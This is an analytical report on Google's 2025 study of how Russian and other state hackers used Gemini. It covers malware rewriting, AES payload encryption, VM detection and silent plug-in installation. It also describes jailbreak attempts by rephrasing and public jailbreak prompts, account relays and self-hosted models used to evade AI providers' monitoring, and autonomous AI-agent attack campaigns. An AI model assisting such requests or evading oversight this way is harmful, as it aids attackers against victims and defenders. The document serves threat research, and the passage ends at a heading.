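# Russian State Hackers' Limited Use of Gemini in Google's January 2025 Report

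## How Google studied state hackers' use of Gemini

On 29 January 2025, Google published a study of how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Gemini, its AI assistant. It found only three Russian hacking groups among the users, and most of their use looked harmless. One of the three asked for help with a few coding tasks, including reworking publicly available malware.

The finding describes 2024, and attackers' use of AI has advanced since then. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an intrusion that Google believes AI carried out entirely without human involvement, although Google named no group or state behind it. The 2025 study is therefore a poor guide to what Russian hackers do with AI today. Its reliability for 2024 depends on how Google gathered its evidence.

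### The authors and their terms

The study is *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). GTIG combines Google's Threat Analysis Group with Mandiant Intelligence. Its job is to track and disrupt state hackers, propaganda networks and serious criminals who threaten Google, its users or its customers. Unlike most outside researchers, it could look at what hackers had typed into a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers requests in words or computer code.

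Google also had a stake in the result. On the day it published the study, it released policy recommendations and an essay by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, in its collection *AI and security* (2025). In the essay, *AI and the future of national security*, Walker drew on the study to argue that defenders were still ahead of attackers, and asked government and industry to work together to keep it that way. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but Google chose which numbers to release, and nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis.

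GTIG uses "advanced persistent threat" (APT) to mean government-backed hacking, whether for spying or destruction, and an APT group is a team that does it. Information operations (IO) are deceptive, coordinated attempts to influence people online, for instance through fake accounts. GTIG counted hackers and propagandists separately, so its count of three Russian APT groups excludes the four Russia-linked propaganda groups.

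GTIG organized the hackers' requests using the attack lifecycle, the stages of an intrusion from first research to final damage. Its version has seven stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | A request GTIG placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Research on US-based IT service providers |
| Weaponization | Builds or adapts malicious code | Rewriting public malware in another programming language |
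| Delivery | Gets a lure or malicious file to the victim | Explaining advanced phishing techniques |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | Explaining publicly reported vulnerabilities |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Putting an Outlook plug-in on every computer silently |
| Command and control | Steers the compromised machines from afar | Code to read Windows event logs remotely |
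| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | A script to extract emails from Gmail |

Taken together, the APT groups asked about all seven stages. The weaponization example in the table is one of the Russian requests.

In AI safety research, "uplift" means how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than the same attacker could do with search engines, manuals, colleagues and existing tools. The gain can be in speed, scale or ability. A novel capability is an attack technique that did not exist before. A hacker can gain a lot of uplift without any novel capability, for example by using AI to write phishing emails ten times faster.

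GTIG wanted to know how the groups were using AI and whether any of that use amounted to a new kind of attack. It did not use the word "uplift" or compare hackers working with and without Gemini. Its main conclusion was that hackers were getting "productivity gains" but no novel capabilities. *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported both claims. The claim about capabilities is better supported, because analysts could check for new techniques, at least roughly, by reading the prompts. The gain in speed is a reasonable guess from the kinds of task the hackers brought, but GTIG published no measurement of it.

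### From a known group to its prompts

Sandra Joyce, who runs Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) that her analysts track known threat actors and then investigate how those actors are trying to use Gemini. GTIG follows each group and its infrastructure through what it calls "technical signals". It did not list these signals, which is understandable, since the hackers could use a list to work out what to change.

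Next, GTIG matched those signals against activity on Google's platforms. For example, if analysts had tied a server to a phishing campaign and someone then logged in to Gemini from that server, GTIG would have reason to connect the account to the group behind the campaign.

GTIG then examined the prompts that users typed, using both human review and LLM-assisted analysis. It did not explain how it divided the work between people and software, or how often the software misclassified a prompt.

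GTIG relied heavily on users' identities to interpret their prompts. One Chinese group wanted help with Impacket, a toolkit for working with network protocols that many administrators use legitimately. GTIG classed the request as malicious because of the group's record. North Korean users asked about average salaries and job postings, as any job seeker might, and GTIG connected those questions to North Korea's scheme for placing undercover IT workers in Western companies. Sometimes GTIG had stronger evidence than a group's general reputation. For example, one North Korean group asked Gemini about organizations that Google had already caught the group trying to hack.

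GTIG started with the groups it tracks and then examined their prompts, so its analysis included mundane requests as well as alarming ones. This allowed it to conclude that most Russian use appeared benign, which a search for dangerous-looking prompts would have missed. The analysis leaves out alarming prompts from anyone GTIG cannot connect to a tracked group.

GTIG gave no dates for its "period of analysis", but a Google spokesperson told TechTarget, for *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, that the research took place over the course of 2024. This doesn't establish when the hackers sent their prompts. However, GTIG later referred to a "baseline observed in 2024" in the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), so it seems fair to treat the data as a record of 2024.

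GTIG studied use of the Gemini web application, the chatbot that people open in a browser, and found APT groups from more than 20 countries using it. SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* put the number of groups above 40, probably by adding up the groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, the four countries that GTIG described individually. The real total must be higher, because GTIG also found at least one group from each of the other countries.

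GTIG released few figures on how much anyone used Gemini. It gave counts of groups and a few percentages, for example that Iran accounted for three quarters of all IO prompts, but no prompt totals by country. The Iranian figure means that Russian propagandists accounted for at most one quarter of IO prompts. No published figure sets a similar upper limit for Russian hackers. GTIG gave only the phrase "limited use", a count of three groups, and a "handful of tasks" from one group.

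GTIG also did not disclose how many Russian groups it had looked for, so readers cannot tell whether the three it found using Gemini were most of them or a small fraction.

Alex Delamotte of SentinelLabs and Sergey Shykevich of Check Point both told TechTarget that Google's findings matched what they were seeing, which was mostly hackers using AI to streamline ordinary work. Their quoted comments support Google's account of what hackers use AI for, but they don't address Russia, so the ranking of countries is based only on Google's data.

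### What Google could not see

A hacker who opens a new account over a connection with no link to anything Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks looks like any other Gemini user in Google's records. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described groups working to avoid such links with tools that register accounts automatically, browsers that disguise the device, and relay services that pool many accounts behind one connection. One China-linked group used a relay to combine Gemini accounts with accounts for Claude and OpenAI's models. These cases are good evidence of a gap in Google's tracking, but the state-linked ones that GTIG named were all Chinese and were reported more than a year after the original study, so they don't show that Russian groups were using the gap in 2024.

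Google also could not see prompts to other companies' models, so its records did not cover some Russian use of AI. As SC Media noted, Microsoft and OpenAI had already reported in 2024 that state hackers from Russia and other countries were using ChatGPT in a limited and experimental way. GTIG's January 2025 study includes some notes on non-Google tools, but none on their use by Russian hacking groups. The notes are mainly about North Korean hackers and about propagandists, including a pro-Russian network of fake news sites.

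Hackers can also use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. If a group runs one on its own computers, no AI company receives the prompts. Google would see little more if another company hosted the model. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found the Russian group APT28 using malware that sent requests to an open-weight model through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The prompts were in the malware itself, so reading Gemini conversations would not have revealed them.

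The stated scope excluded even some uses of Gemini, because software can send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API) without anyone opening the web application. This gap may have mattered little in 2024, but by mid-2025 GTIG had found an experimental piece of malware, of unknown authorship, designed to call the Gemini API and have the model rewrite the malware's code.

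Another limit is that prompts record what users wanted from Gemini, but don't show whether they used the replies in real attacks. For most of the 2024 requests, GTIG offered no evidence either way. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported better evidence from the last quarter of 2025, when analysts saw direct and indirect links between misuse of Gemini and hacking campaigns.

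GTIG has since widened its sources. By May 2026 it was drawing on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins and its own research as well as on Gemini, and the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also covers other companies' tools. This makes the later reports better evidence but harder to compare with the first one. If Russian hackers appear more often in 2026 than in 2024, part of the increase may come from Google looking in more places.

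The unlinked accounts are the most troublesome gap for anyone comparing countries, because nothing guarantees that every country's hackers hide equally well. An invented example gives a sense of the possible distortion. Countries A and B each have 10 hacking groups. Each group has 5 Gemini accounts, and each account sends 20 prompts a year, so both countries send exactly 1,000 prompts. Country A's hackers are careless, and GTIG manages to link 40 of their 50 accounts to known groups. Country B's hackers are careful, and GTIG links only 10 of 50. What GTIG observes is

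observed prompts = real prompts × share of accounts linked

which comes to 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 for country A and 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 for country B. Country B seems to use Gemini a quarter as much, though the real use is identical. To correct the figures, GTIG would need to know what share of each country's accounts it had linked, and it cannot know that without knowing about the accounts it missed.

Counting groups instead of prompts may help, since one linked account is enough to put a group on the list. If country B's 10 linked accounts are spread at random among its 10 groups, GTIG will list about 7 of those groups, compared with nearly all of country A's. But some groups are probably more careless than others. If all 10 linked accounts belong to two careless groups, GTIG will report only those two for country B, and the other eight will appear not to have used Gemini.

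## What the Russian groups asked for and how much it could have helped

### The requests

GTIG found three Russia-backed APT groups using Gemini and judged that most of their use "appeared benign, rather than threat-enabling". It gave no examples of the benign use. One of the groups, which GTIG did not name, asked for help with "a handful of tasks", including:

- rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language
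- adding encryption, using a cipher called AES, to code that the group supplied
- explaining how a block of publicly available malicious code worked

GTIG did not identify the malware or the programming languages, and it did not disclose what the supplied code was for.

In the summary of the same study, GTIG wrote that the Russian groups' use "focused on coding tasks". TechTarget went a little further, calling it "predominantly coding assistance". These descriptions could be consistent with "mostly benign" if the groups mainly asked for help with harmless code, but GTIG doesn't say so in its detailed account, where it attributes all the coding requests it describes to one group. More likely, the summary covers only the Russian use that GTIG found notable, so it is safer to rely on the detailed account.

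GTIG did not explain how it decided a prompt was benign. A hacker who asks for a polite translation of an invitation could be preparing a phishing email. But GTIG knew these users were state hackers, and in other cases it treated ordinary-looking requests as malicious because of who sent them. Any bias was probably towards suspicion, so its "benign" label deserves some weight.

GTIG also did not report whether Gemini fulfilled the three requests. It said only, in general terms, that Gemini helped with common jobs, "even simple coding tasks", and gave safety responses to more elaborate or openly malicious ones. Gemini would probably have explained code and added a standard cipher, and it would probably have refused to rewrite known malware if it recognized the malware. But this is guesswork, because the refusals weren't very predictable. In one case, an APT group asked for code to convert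 text between two encodings. Gemini supplied it in Python, then gave a safety response when the group asked for the same code in VBScript. We can therefore estimate only how much Gemini could have helped the Russian group if it had answered.

### What the tasks involve

To translate a program, a programmer works out what each part does, writes the equivalent in the new language, finds substitutes for any ready-made components the original relied on, and tests the result until the two versions behave alike. This is tedious, but a programmer who knows both languages and has the original code can do it without AI.

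Attackers may translate public malware into another programming language to evade antivirus software, which works partly by comparing files with signatures, or patterns taken from known malware. Public malware is especially likely to have a signature because defenders can download it too. A translated version does the same things but looks different as a file, so it may get past a signature check, though security software that watches how programs behave could still catch it. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that evasion was the motive in a later case, in which experimental malware prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code. It gave no motive for the Russian request, and the hackers may simply have wanted a tool that worked with their existing software.

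AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that the US government adopted in 2001. It uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data. Web browsers, messaging apps and encrypted hard drives all use it. Attackers use it to hide malicious code from scanners, to conceal stolen data as it leaves a network, or to lock a victim's files for ransom. GTIG filed the Russian request under "payload crafting". A payload is the part of an attack that does the intended harm, so the request was probably about hiding malicious code. Programmers almost never need to write AES from scratch, because every major programming language has free, documented libraries for it. Connecting one to an existing program is routine.

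The request for an explanation is the most ambiguous of the three. Defenders ask the same question when they find suspicious code, and security companies have often already published analyses of well-known malware that answer it. A chatbot can save the reader from searching for such an analysis or reading the code line by line.

GTIG did not report any connection between the three requests, but they could have been steps in one project, in which the group learned how a public tool worked, rewrote it and encrypted part of it.

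### Time saved and ability gained

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways AI can help attackers. "Throughput uplift" is an increase in the speed and scale of attacks, and "capability uplift" is an improvement in skills that lets more people launch sophisticated attacks.

For a competent programmer, all three Russian requests fall under throughput. The value of the saved time depends on how often the group makes such requests. As an invented example, suppose a programmer needs 10 hours to translate a small tool by hand and 3 hours with a chatbot, including the time spent checking its work. One translation saves 7 hours, which is less than 2% of an operation that takes 400 hours. But if the group translates or rewrites a tool every week to stay ahead of antivirus software, it saves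 7 × 52 = 364 hours a year, or about nine 40-hour weeks. GTIG saw only a handful of tasks, so at least the accounts it had found were much closer to the one-off case.

Someone who doesn't know the new language might need weeks to learn enough of it, or might give up, so a working translation would increase what they could do. The gain would be smaller for the group as a whole, since a state hacking group presumably has other programmers to ask. We can't tell from the requests how skilled the user was, because a beginner might ask what a piece of malware does, and so might an expert who doesn't want to read 500 lines of someone else's code.

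### Google's verdict on uplift

GTIG concluded that attackers across all the countries in its study became more productive with Gemini but did not gain novel capabilities. It wrote that generative AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume" and that current LLMs on their own were unlikely to give them breakthrough capabilities. It did not separately assess how much Gemini helped the Russian groups.

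GTIG compared AI's usefulness to skilled attackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is a framework with a large collection of ready-made attack code, and Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for simulating intrusions. Security professionals use both to test defenses, and attackers use them to break in. Both can be useful without new techniques because they spare users the work of building everything themselves. A chatbot that became as useful to hackers as Cobalt Strike would therefore be a serious problem for defenders, even if it provided no new techniques.

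GTIG thought that less skilled attackers could also use AI to learn, develop tools more quickly and adopt existing techniques. Some of that would make them more capable, even though the techniques are old.

Kent Walker said defenders were still ahead "for now". TelecomTalk's *US Must Act Now to Protect AI Leadership and National Security* quoted his concession that attackers could use generative AI to "accelerate and amplify attacks". The Gemini study can't show who was ahead, because GTIG examined attackers' prompts and did not measure what defenders gained from AI over the same period.

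Google also credited Gemini's safeguards with preventing more disruptive uses. The safeguards did block some requests, but GTIG may have seen nothing more disruptive because the models of 2024 weren't capable enough or because the hackers didn't try very hard. GTIG said the hackers' attempts to get around the safeguards were basic and mostly involved rephrasing a request, repeating it, or pasting in a publicly available jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's restrictions.

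Rodriguez and colleagues provide some evidence that the models lacked the ability. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, allowing it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11:

| Difficulty | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (basic instruction-following) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 28 |
| Hard | 1 | 12 |

The model's success rate was 30% on malware development and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck in loops. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded, much as GTIG had, that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. Rodriguez's group and GTIG both work for Google and share data, so their conclusions aren't independent. The model also worked alone in these tests, so the scores don't measure how much it would help a team like the Russian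 one. A skilled hacker who corrects its syntax errors and breaks the problem into smaller pieces should get better results.

The shared data came from GTIG's catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues used this data and records of other incidents to choose seven typical kinds of attack, and they named GTIG's study of Gemini misuse as a source. Their real examples include adding "malware encryption functionality" to existing code, which closely resembles the Russian request. They didn't break the 12,000 attempts down by country, so the total doesn't show how much Russian groups used Gemini.

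They also argued that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it makes slow, expensive or highly skilled stages much faster, cheaper or easier. Their example was finding an unknown vulnerability, which can take an expert months. By this standard, the Russian requests look minor. Translating public malware and adding a standard cipher were already easy, so making them easier would not have helped the hackers much.

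### From "nothing new" to "little help"

Alex Delamotte of SentinelLabs objected to Google taking comfort from Gemini's refusals to write openly malicious code. Delamotte told TechTarget that attackers were readily generating code that was "not inherently malicious" and that there was a "huge breadth of opportunity" to streamline operations this way without breaking a model's rules. The example was a Chinese group's request for code to read Windows event logs. Delamotte compared this to how red teams, which are hired to attack an organization's systems as a test, save development time by borrowing open-source code.

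GTIG reported that Chinese request but didn't say whether Gemini fulfilled it, so the example is weaker than Delamotte made it sound. The general point still holds, and the Russian encryption request illustrates it well. AES encryption code is the same in a banking app as in malware, so a model that sees only the code may have no reason to refuse.

Sergey Shykevich of Check Point agreed with Google more straightforwardly. He said that his company still had not seen AI produce sophisticated or previously unseen malware. But the uses he listed included writing phishing emails, developing scripts and helping to create harmful code, so his account is compatible with AI helping attackers a great deal.

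The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. AI can help an attacker by reducing the resources needed to use a technique, or by making it possible to use one that was otherwise out of reach, even if the technique isn't new. The absence of novel capabilities therefore doesn't show that Gemini was of little help, and GTIG never claimed that it did.

The Russian groups probably got little from Gemini in 2024. GTIG saw few worrying requests, the tasks were routine, and free alternatives existed for all of them. These reasons would be much weaker if one of these groups had been making such requests every day on another company's chatbot.

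### How Google revised its verdict

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) changed its general verdict within the year. In November 2025, it announced that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity gains and had begun deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five malware families with AI features. Three had appeared in real operations, including one used by the Russian group APT28, and the other two were experimental. Google's Sandra Joyce described this as a new phase in attackers' use of AI.

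The revision was narrower than it sounded, because the new element was malware that, while running, sends requests to a model. GTIG mostly repeated the January finding of productivity gains when it discussed hackers' conversations with Gemini in the same report, and it reused the Metasploit and Cobalt Strike comparison.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group called LLMs "essential tools" for government-backed hackers, who used them for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. It added that it had not yet seen APT or IO groups achieve breakthrough capabilities that "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That is a much higher threshold than the "novel capabilities" of its January 2025 report. A group could invent a new technique with AI and still fall well short of it, so the 2026 statement is a weaker reassurance than the 2025 one.

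In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) told TechTarget that hackers who used Gemini for vulnerability research focused on publicly reported flaws. By May 2026, GTIG was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. It had also found the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed was developed with AI. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, although they would still have needed valid passwords. GTIG inferred the use of AI from the code's textbook formatting, tutorial-like comments and invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used Gemini.

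The September 2026 revision dealt with the autonomy of AI agents in attacks. According to CyberInsider, GTIG described a financially motivated attacker who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a credential theft campaign in less than six hours. The attacker eventually compromised thousands of credentials. The hacking techniques were old, but GTIG thought the case mattered because the agents worked quickly and independently. GTIG had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to find zero-day flaws and exploit them against real targets.

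The Russian-speaking hackers' automated attack came in November 2026. Otto explained that the hackers' system compares widely used software before and after each security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and launches it. Because the vendor has already fixed these flaws, the system is not quite the zero-day machine that GTIG had looked for in September. GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that such attacks did not rely on "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed problems far faster and on a far larger scale, as Mancini (2026) reported for The Hill.

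The 2026 cases are the best evidence that AI can help attackers considerably even when it gives them no new techniques. Google's analysts found familiar techniques in both the September and November cases but still considered the cases serious, because AI had taken over so much of the work. These cases don't make the Russian requests of 2024 more important, because someone who asks a chatbot to translate a program still has to choose the target, deliver the malware and run the operation.

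### Russian propagandists

GTIG reported more about Russian propagandists than about Russian hackers. It found four Russia-linked IO groups using Gemini. Half of their activity came from KRYMSKYBRIDGE, GTIG's name for a group linked to a Russian consulting firm that works with the government. About 40% came from actors associated with state-sponsored entities that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin had controlled. The remaining share, roughly 10%, includes Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for imitating the websites of real news organizations.

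The propagandists mostly asked for general research, on subjects from the war in Ukraine to the subscription plans of online services. They also used Gemini to translate text to and from Russian, rewrite article titles to attract more attention, draft a proposal for a social media agency, and plan campaigns for different platforms and regions. Some asked about tools for building chatbots and working with LLMs. GTIG thought this might mean they wanted AI systems on infrastructure they controlled.

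Rodriguez and colleagues include one of the Russian groups' requests, for ideas for a PR campaign "and accompanying visual designs", word for word in their list of cyberattack examples. Their figure of 12,000 attempts therefore seems to include propaganda as well as hacking, which is another reason not to treat it as a count of hackers' prompts.

Gemini probably suited the propagandists' work better than the hackers'. Writing, translating and repackaging text is a large part of running an influence campaign, while translating malware is a small part of an intrusion. The propagandists' requests were also harder for Google to block, since a legitimate marketing agency might send the same ones. But producing text faster only helps a propagandist if people read and believe it. GTIG wrote in its November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 reports that it had not found the content IO groups were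 creating with Gemini in circulation, and that their use of Gemini had produced no breakthrough for their campaigns.

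## How Iranian, Chinese and North Korean use compared

Hackers from Iran, China and North Korea gave analysts much more to read than the Russians did. GTIG reported these groups and uses for the four countries:

| Country | APT groups seen using Gemini | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Over 10 | Research on defense organizations and experts, known vulnerabilities, phishing content |
| China | Over 20 | Reconnaissance, scripting, troubleshooting, getting deeper into networks |
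| North Korea | Nine | Research on targets, malware scripting, job applications for covert IT workers |
| Russia | Three | Mostly benign use, plus a few coding tasks |

### Why the group counts can mislead

Iran was the heaviest user of Gemini, although China had the most groups using it. The number of groups doesn't measure how many prompts each one sent. If, for example, 12 Iranian groups sent more prompts in total than 22 Chinese groups, the average Iranian group sent more than 1.8 times as many as the average Chinese group.

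One group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian APT use, which raised that average. Iran had at least 11 groups, so the others averaged under 7% each, and APT42 used Gemini more than four times as much as that. Without APT42, Iran might not have been ahead of China.

The propaganda figures show the same kind of gap. Eight of the 15 IO groups that GTIG described (53%) were Iranian, but they sent 75% of the prompts.

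GTIG called Russian use "limited", so Russia's ranking as a light user doesn't depend on the count of three groups. The nine North Korean groups' requests covered a wide range of work, and GTIG didn't describe their use as more limited, although Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* did.

### Iran: phishing and defense research

APT42 probably has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to *Google: Iran has moved to using AI in its cyber operations* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site Ynet. In 2024 the group used Gemini in a phishing campaign. It researched individual policy and defense experts, generated cybersecurity-themed material tailored to a US defense organization, and asked for translations in fluent English. The language help may have been especially useful because, as GTIG later pointed out, people have long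 relied on poor grammar and awkward phrasing to spot phishing.

GTIG was inconsistent about what APT42 mostly used Gemini for. It wrote that the group's activity reflected a focus on phishing, but also that "the majority of APT42's efforts" went into researching publicly known vulnerabilities. It may have meant that most of the group's vulnerability research was on publicly known flaws. GTIG's examples include a request for a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023 and questions about flaws in particular products, such as Mikrotik's.

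APT42 also asked for help preparing training material on how red teams can use AI tools. GTIG thought the group was probably studying how to use AI for its own attacks.

Other Iranian groups asked about jamming F-35 fighter jets, anti-drone systems and Israel's missile defenses. Military analysts might ask the same questions without planning to hack anyone. Iranian groups' heavier use of Gemini therefore doesn't show that they got the most help with hacking. Some of their requests, however, were more directly related to hacking, such as how to extract text messages and contacts from Android phones.

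### China: help inside the network

GTIG compared the Chinese groups to an IT administrator trying to streamline, troubleshoot or automate routine work. Many of their requests seemed to be for help working inside networks they had already entered.

One Chinese group asked how to sign an Outlook plug-in and install it silently on every computer. It also asked how to add a self-signed certificate to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and computers. The two requests may have been related. Computers normally distrust software signed with a certificate that its author made, but an administrator can use Active Directory to make every computer in the organization trust that certificate. An intruder with administrator privileges could do the same and then distribute a malicious plug-in. GTIG did not say whether the group planned this.

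The same group wanted a command to find the IP addresses of administrators on the domain controller, the server that runs Active Directory. Intruders could use the addresses to locate the computers where the most powerful accounts are in use. Other Chinese hackers asked how to record passwords on VMware vCenter, which administrators use to manage large numbers of virtual machines.

Chinese groups used Gemini before break-ins as well. They looked for the domain names of targets in eight countries, mostly government agencies, and asked about publicly available information on US intelligence personnel.

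Gemini did not always help. One group could not get its help reverse engineering Carbon Black, a security product that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Another, APT41, asked Gemini to reveal its IP address, kernel version and network configuration, but got only general, public information.

### North Korea: job applications and malware

North Korea's covert IT workers use false identities and send their wages to the regime. According to GTIG, they number in the thousands and have affected hundreds of US companies. One North Korean group used Gemini to draft cover letters and work proposals from job descriptions, and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. North Korean users also asked which Discord servers were best for freelancers.

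These requests are harmless in themselves, but a convincing cover letter could help a North Korean worker get into a company's systems without hacking anything. The technical complexity of a request is therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps the person making it.

North Korean hackers also asked for malware code. One group wanted a C++ program to record from a webcam. Gemini produced several versions, and the group's repeated attempts led GTIG to suspect that it was frustrated with the answers. Another group asked for C++ code to detect whether a program was running in a virtual machine. Security researchers often run suspicious files in virtual machines, so malware that detects one can stay inactive and appear harmless. Gemini produced short snippets that performed simple checks.

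North Korean use of AI extended beyond Gemini. GTIG found that a group called APT43 had visited several public chatbots and image generators, and that North Korean IT workers had accounts at Data Annotation Tech, a company that hires people to train AI models.

### Were the Russian requests distinctive?

Each of the three notable Russian requests has a close match elsewhere in GTIG's findings:

| Russian request | Similar request from another country |
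|---|---|
| Rewrite public malware in another language | North Korea: convert part of a Chrome infostealer from Python to Node.js |
| Add AES encryption to supplied code | North Korea: fix errors in a Java program that uses AES |
| Explain public malicious code | China: explain a malicious PHP script |

A Chrome infostealer is malware that collects passwords and other private data from the Chrome browser. GTIG listed "coding a Chrome infostealer" among the hackers' unsuccessful attempts. If GTIG meant the North Korean conversion, the Russian request to translate malware may well have failed too.

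The matches weaken Computer Weekly's suggestion that the Russian interest in encryption was "possibly evidence" of the state's links with ransomware gangs. Ransomware depends on encryption, but the North Korean group that struggled with AES was also working on virtual machine detection and asked about extracting a Windows password. Those requests suggest an interest in avoiding detection and stealing credentials, and GTIG didn't connect the group's encryption work with ransomware.

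North Korean hackers also steal money for their government, so this comparison can't rule out ransomware in either case. The larger problem is that AES is too common to tell ransomware developers from other malware authors. As an invented example, suppose we start with a 20% chance that a Russian state group works with a ransomware gang. Suppose also that a group with such ties has a 30% chance of asking a chatbot for AES help, and a group without them has a 25% chance. After seeing the request, the chance of ties is

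(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.25) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 23%

The request has barely changed the estimate. The real probabilities are unknown, but the update will be small whenever both kinds of group are about equally likely to make the request.

A request for code that goes through a victim's folders, encrypts every file and deletes the backups would be much stronger evidence of ransomware development than a request for AES code. So would a request to protect the AES key with a second cipher, which ransomware developers commonly do so that victims can't recover the key from their own computers. GTIG reported no such requests from Russian groups. It saw hackers add basic instructions for creating ransomware or other malware to public jailbreak prompts, but it didn't name their country. The Russian state may have close links with ransomware gangs, but a request for AES code is almost no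 evidence of those links.

The Russian requests stand out more for their narrow range. GTIG's chart of the attack lifecycle labels only the reconnaissance requests by country, but most of the others can be matched to its lists of each country's requests. Matched this way, Chinese and North Korean requests each appear at five of the seven stages, Iranian requests at three, and Russian requests only at weaponization. The chart shows only selected examples and understates Iran's range, since it omits the research on extracting data from Android phones. Still, GTIG reported no Russian hackers using Gemini to research a target, write a phishing message or move through a network.

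This narrowness is partly due to there being only three Russian requests, all from one group, which can't cover seven stages. One Chinese group accounts for at least four of the published requests, which cover two stages. If GTIG had found 100 notable Russian requests, they might have been as varied as the Chinese ones.

### What the three countries' hackers were doing by 2026

By September 2026, GTIG's John Hultquist was telling reporters to assume that all threat actors used AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. In the cases from that year's reports, Iranian, North Korean and Chinese hackers gave AI larger tasks than in 2024.

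APT42 continued to use Gemini for phishing. In February 2026, GTIG reported that the group had given Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage. It was also using Gemini to write and debug hacking tools. Its projects included a program for collecting Google Maps data and a system for managing SIM cards, according to TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage*. By September, Kahan wrote, APT42 was using AI models to build attack infrastructure and trying to reverse engineer software licensing algorithms, to get around companies' defenses.

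North Korea's APT45 shows the largest change in scale. In May 2026, GTIG reported that the group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. Researchers often publish this kind of code to demonstrate a flaw, and attackers have to find out which exploits are reliable enough to use. GTIG thought APT45 was building a collection of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI. It didn't say which model the group used or how many of the exploits worked, so the number of prompts doesn't show how successful the effort was.

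China's APT31 told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and claimed to be a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a tool that lets AI models operate hacking software. GTIG reported in February 2026 that the group had Gemini analyze the results of tests against specific US targets, including attempts to run code remotely on their systems and bypass their web firewalls. Chinese hackers had mostly asked for help with individual technical problems in 2024, but APT31 asked Gemini to assess a target's weaknesses and plan how to test them. Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week, although Gemini refused its requests for capabilities that violated Google's policies.

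Some Chinese hackers no longer needed an AI company's service. ITPro reported that UNC6508, which had attacked US medical facilities, was running a local model in cloud systems it had broken into. This gave the group computing power at its victims' expense and, as Kahan explained, let it avoid the monitoring that AI companies apply to their commercial models.

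## Why Russian use was low, tested against later cases

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) wrote that the reasons for Russian hackers' low use of Gemini were "unclear" and offered three possibilities. The hackers might have stayed off Western platforms to avoid monitoring, used Russian companies' AI tools or self-hosted models, or favored other Western models. GTIG did not mention a fourth possibility, that Russian hackers used Gemini more than it knew, through accounts it failed to link to them.

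These explanations can overlap, since one group might avoid Western platforms while another prefers ChatGPT. But each leads us to expect something different from later cases:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see later |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Russian state hackers rarely turn up on any Western AI service |
| Russian or self-hosted models | Signs of AI in their malware, but few accounts at Western companies |
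| Other Western models | Accounts at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but few at Google |
| Missed accounts | Gemini use that Google notices but can't attribute |

### Clues in the 2024 data

Hackers from Iran, China and North Korea also had good reason to hide from an American company, but they used Gemini anyway. Secrecy can explain the low Russian use only if Russian hackers were more careful than the others, which is plausible, but GTIG offered no evidence for it. Russia also doesn't seem to have enforced a general ban on Gemini, since Russian propagandists with indirect government ties were using it.

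The secrecy explanation fits better with the finding that most of the Russian hackers' use looked benign. A careful hacker might ask Gemini only harmless questions and do sensitive work with a model that no foreign company could monitor. The group that asked Gemini about malware did not take this precaution.

The only hint in the January 2025 study that Russians wanted to host models themselves is the propagandists' interest in chatbot-building tools.

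Restrictions on access probably don't explain the gap. If Google didn't officially offer Gemini in any of the four countries in 2024, availability can't account for a difference between them. Iranian and Chinese hackers used Gemini the most, so any restrictions on them did not keep them out. Russian state hackers are experienced at disguising where they connect from and could presumably have got in too.

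### APT28 and OpenAI's models

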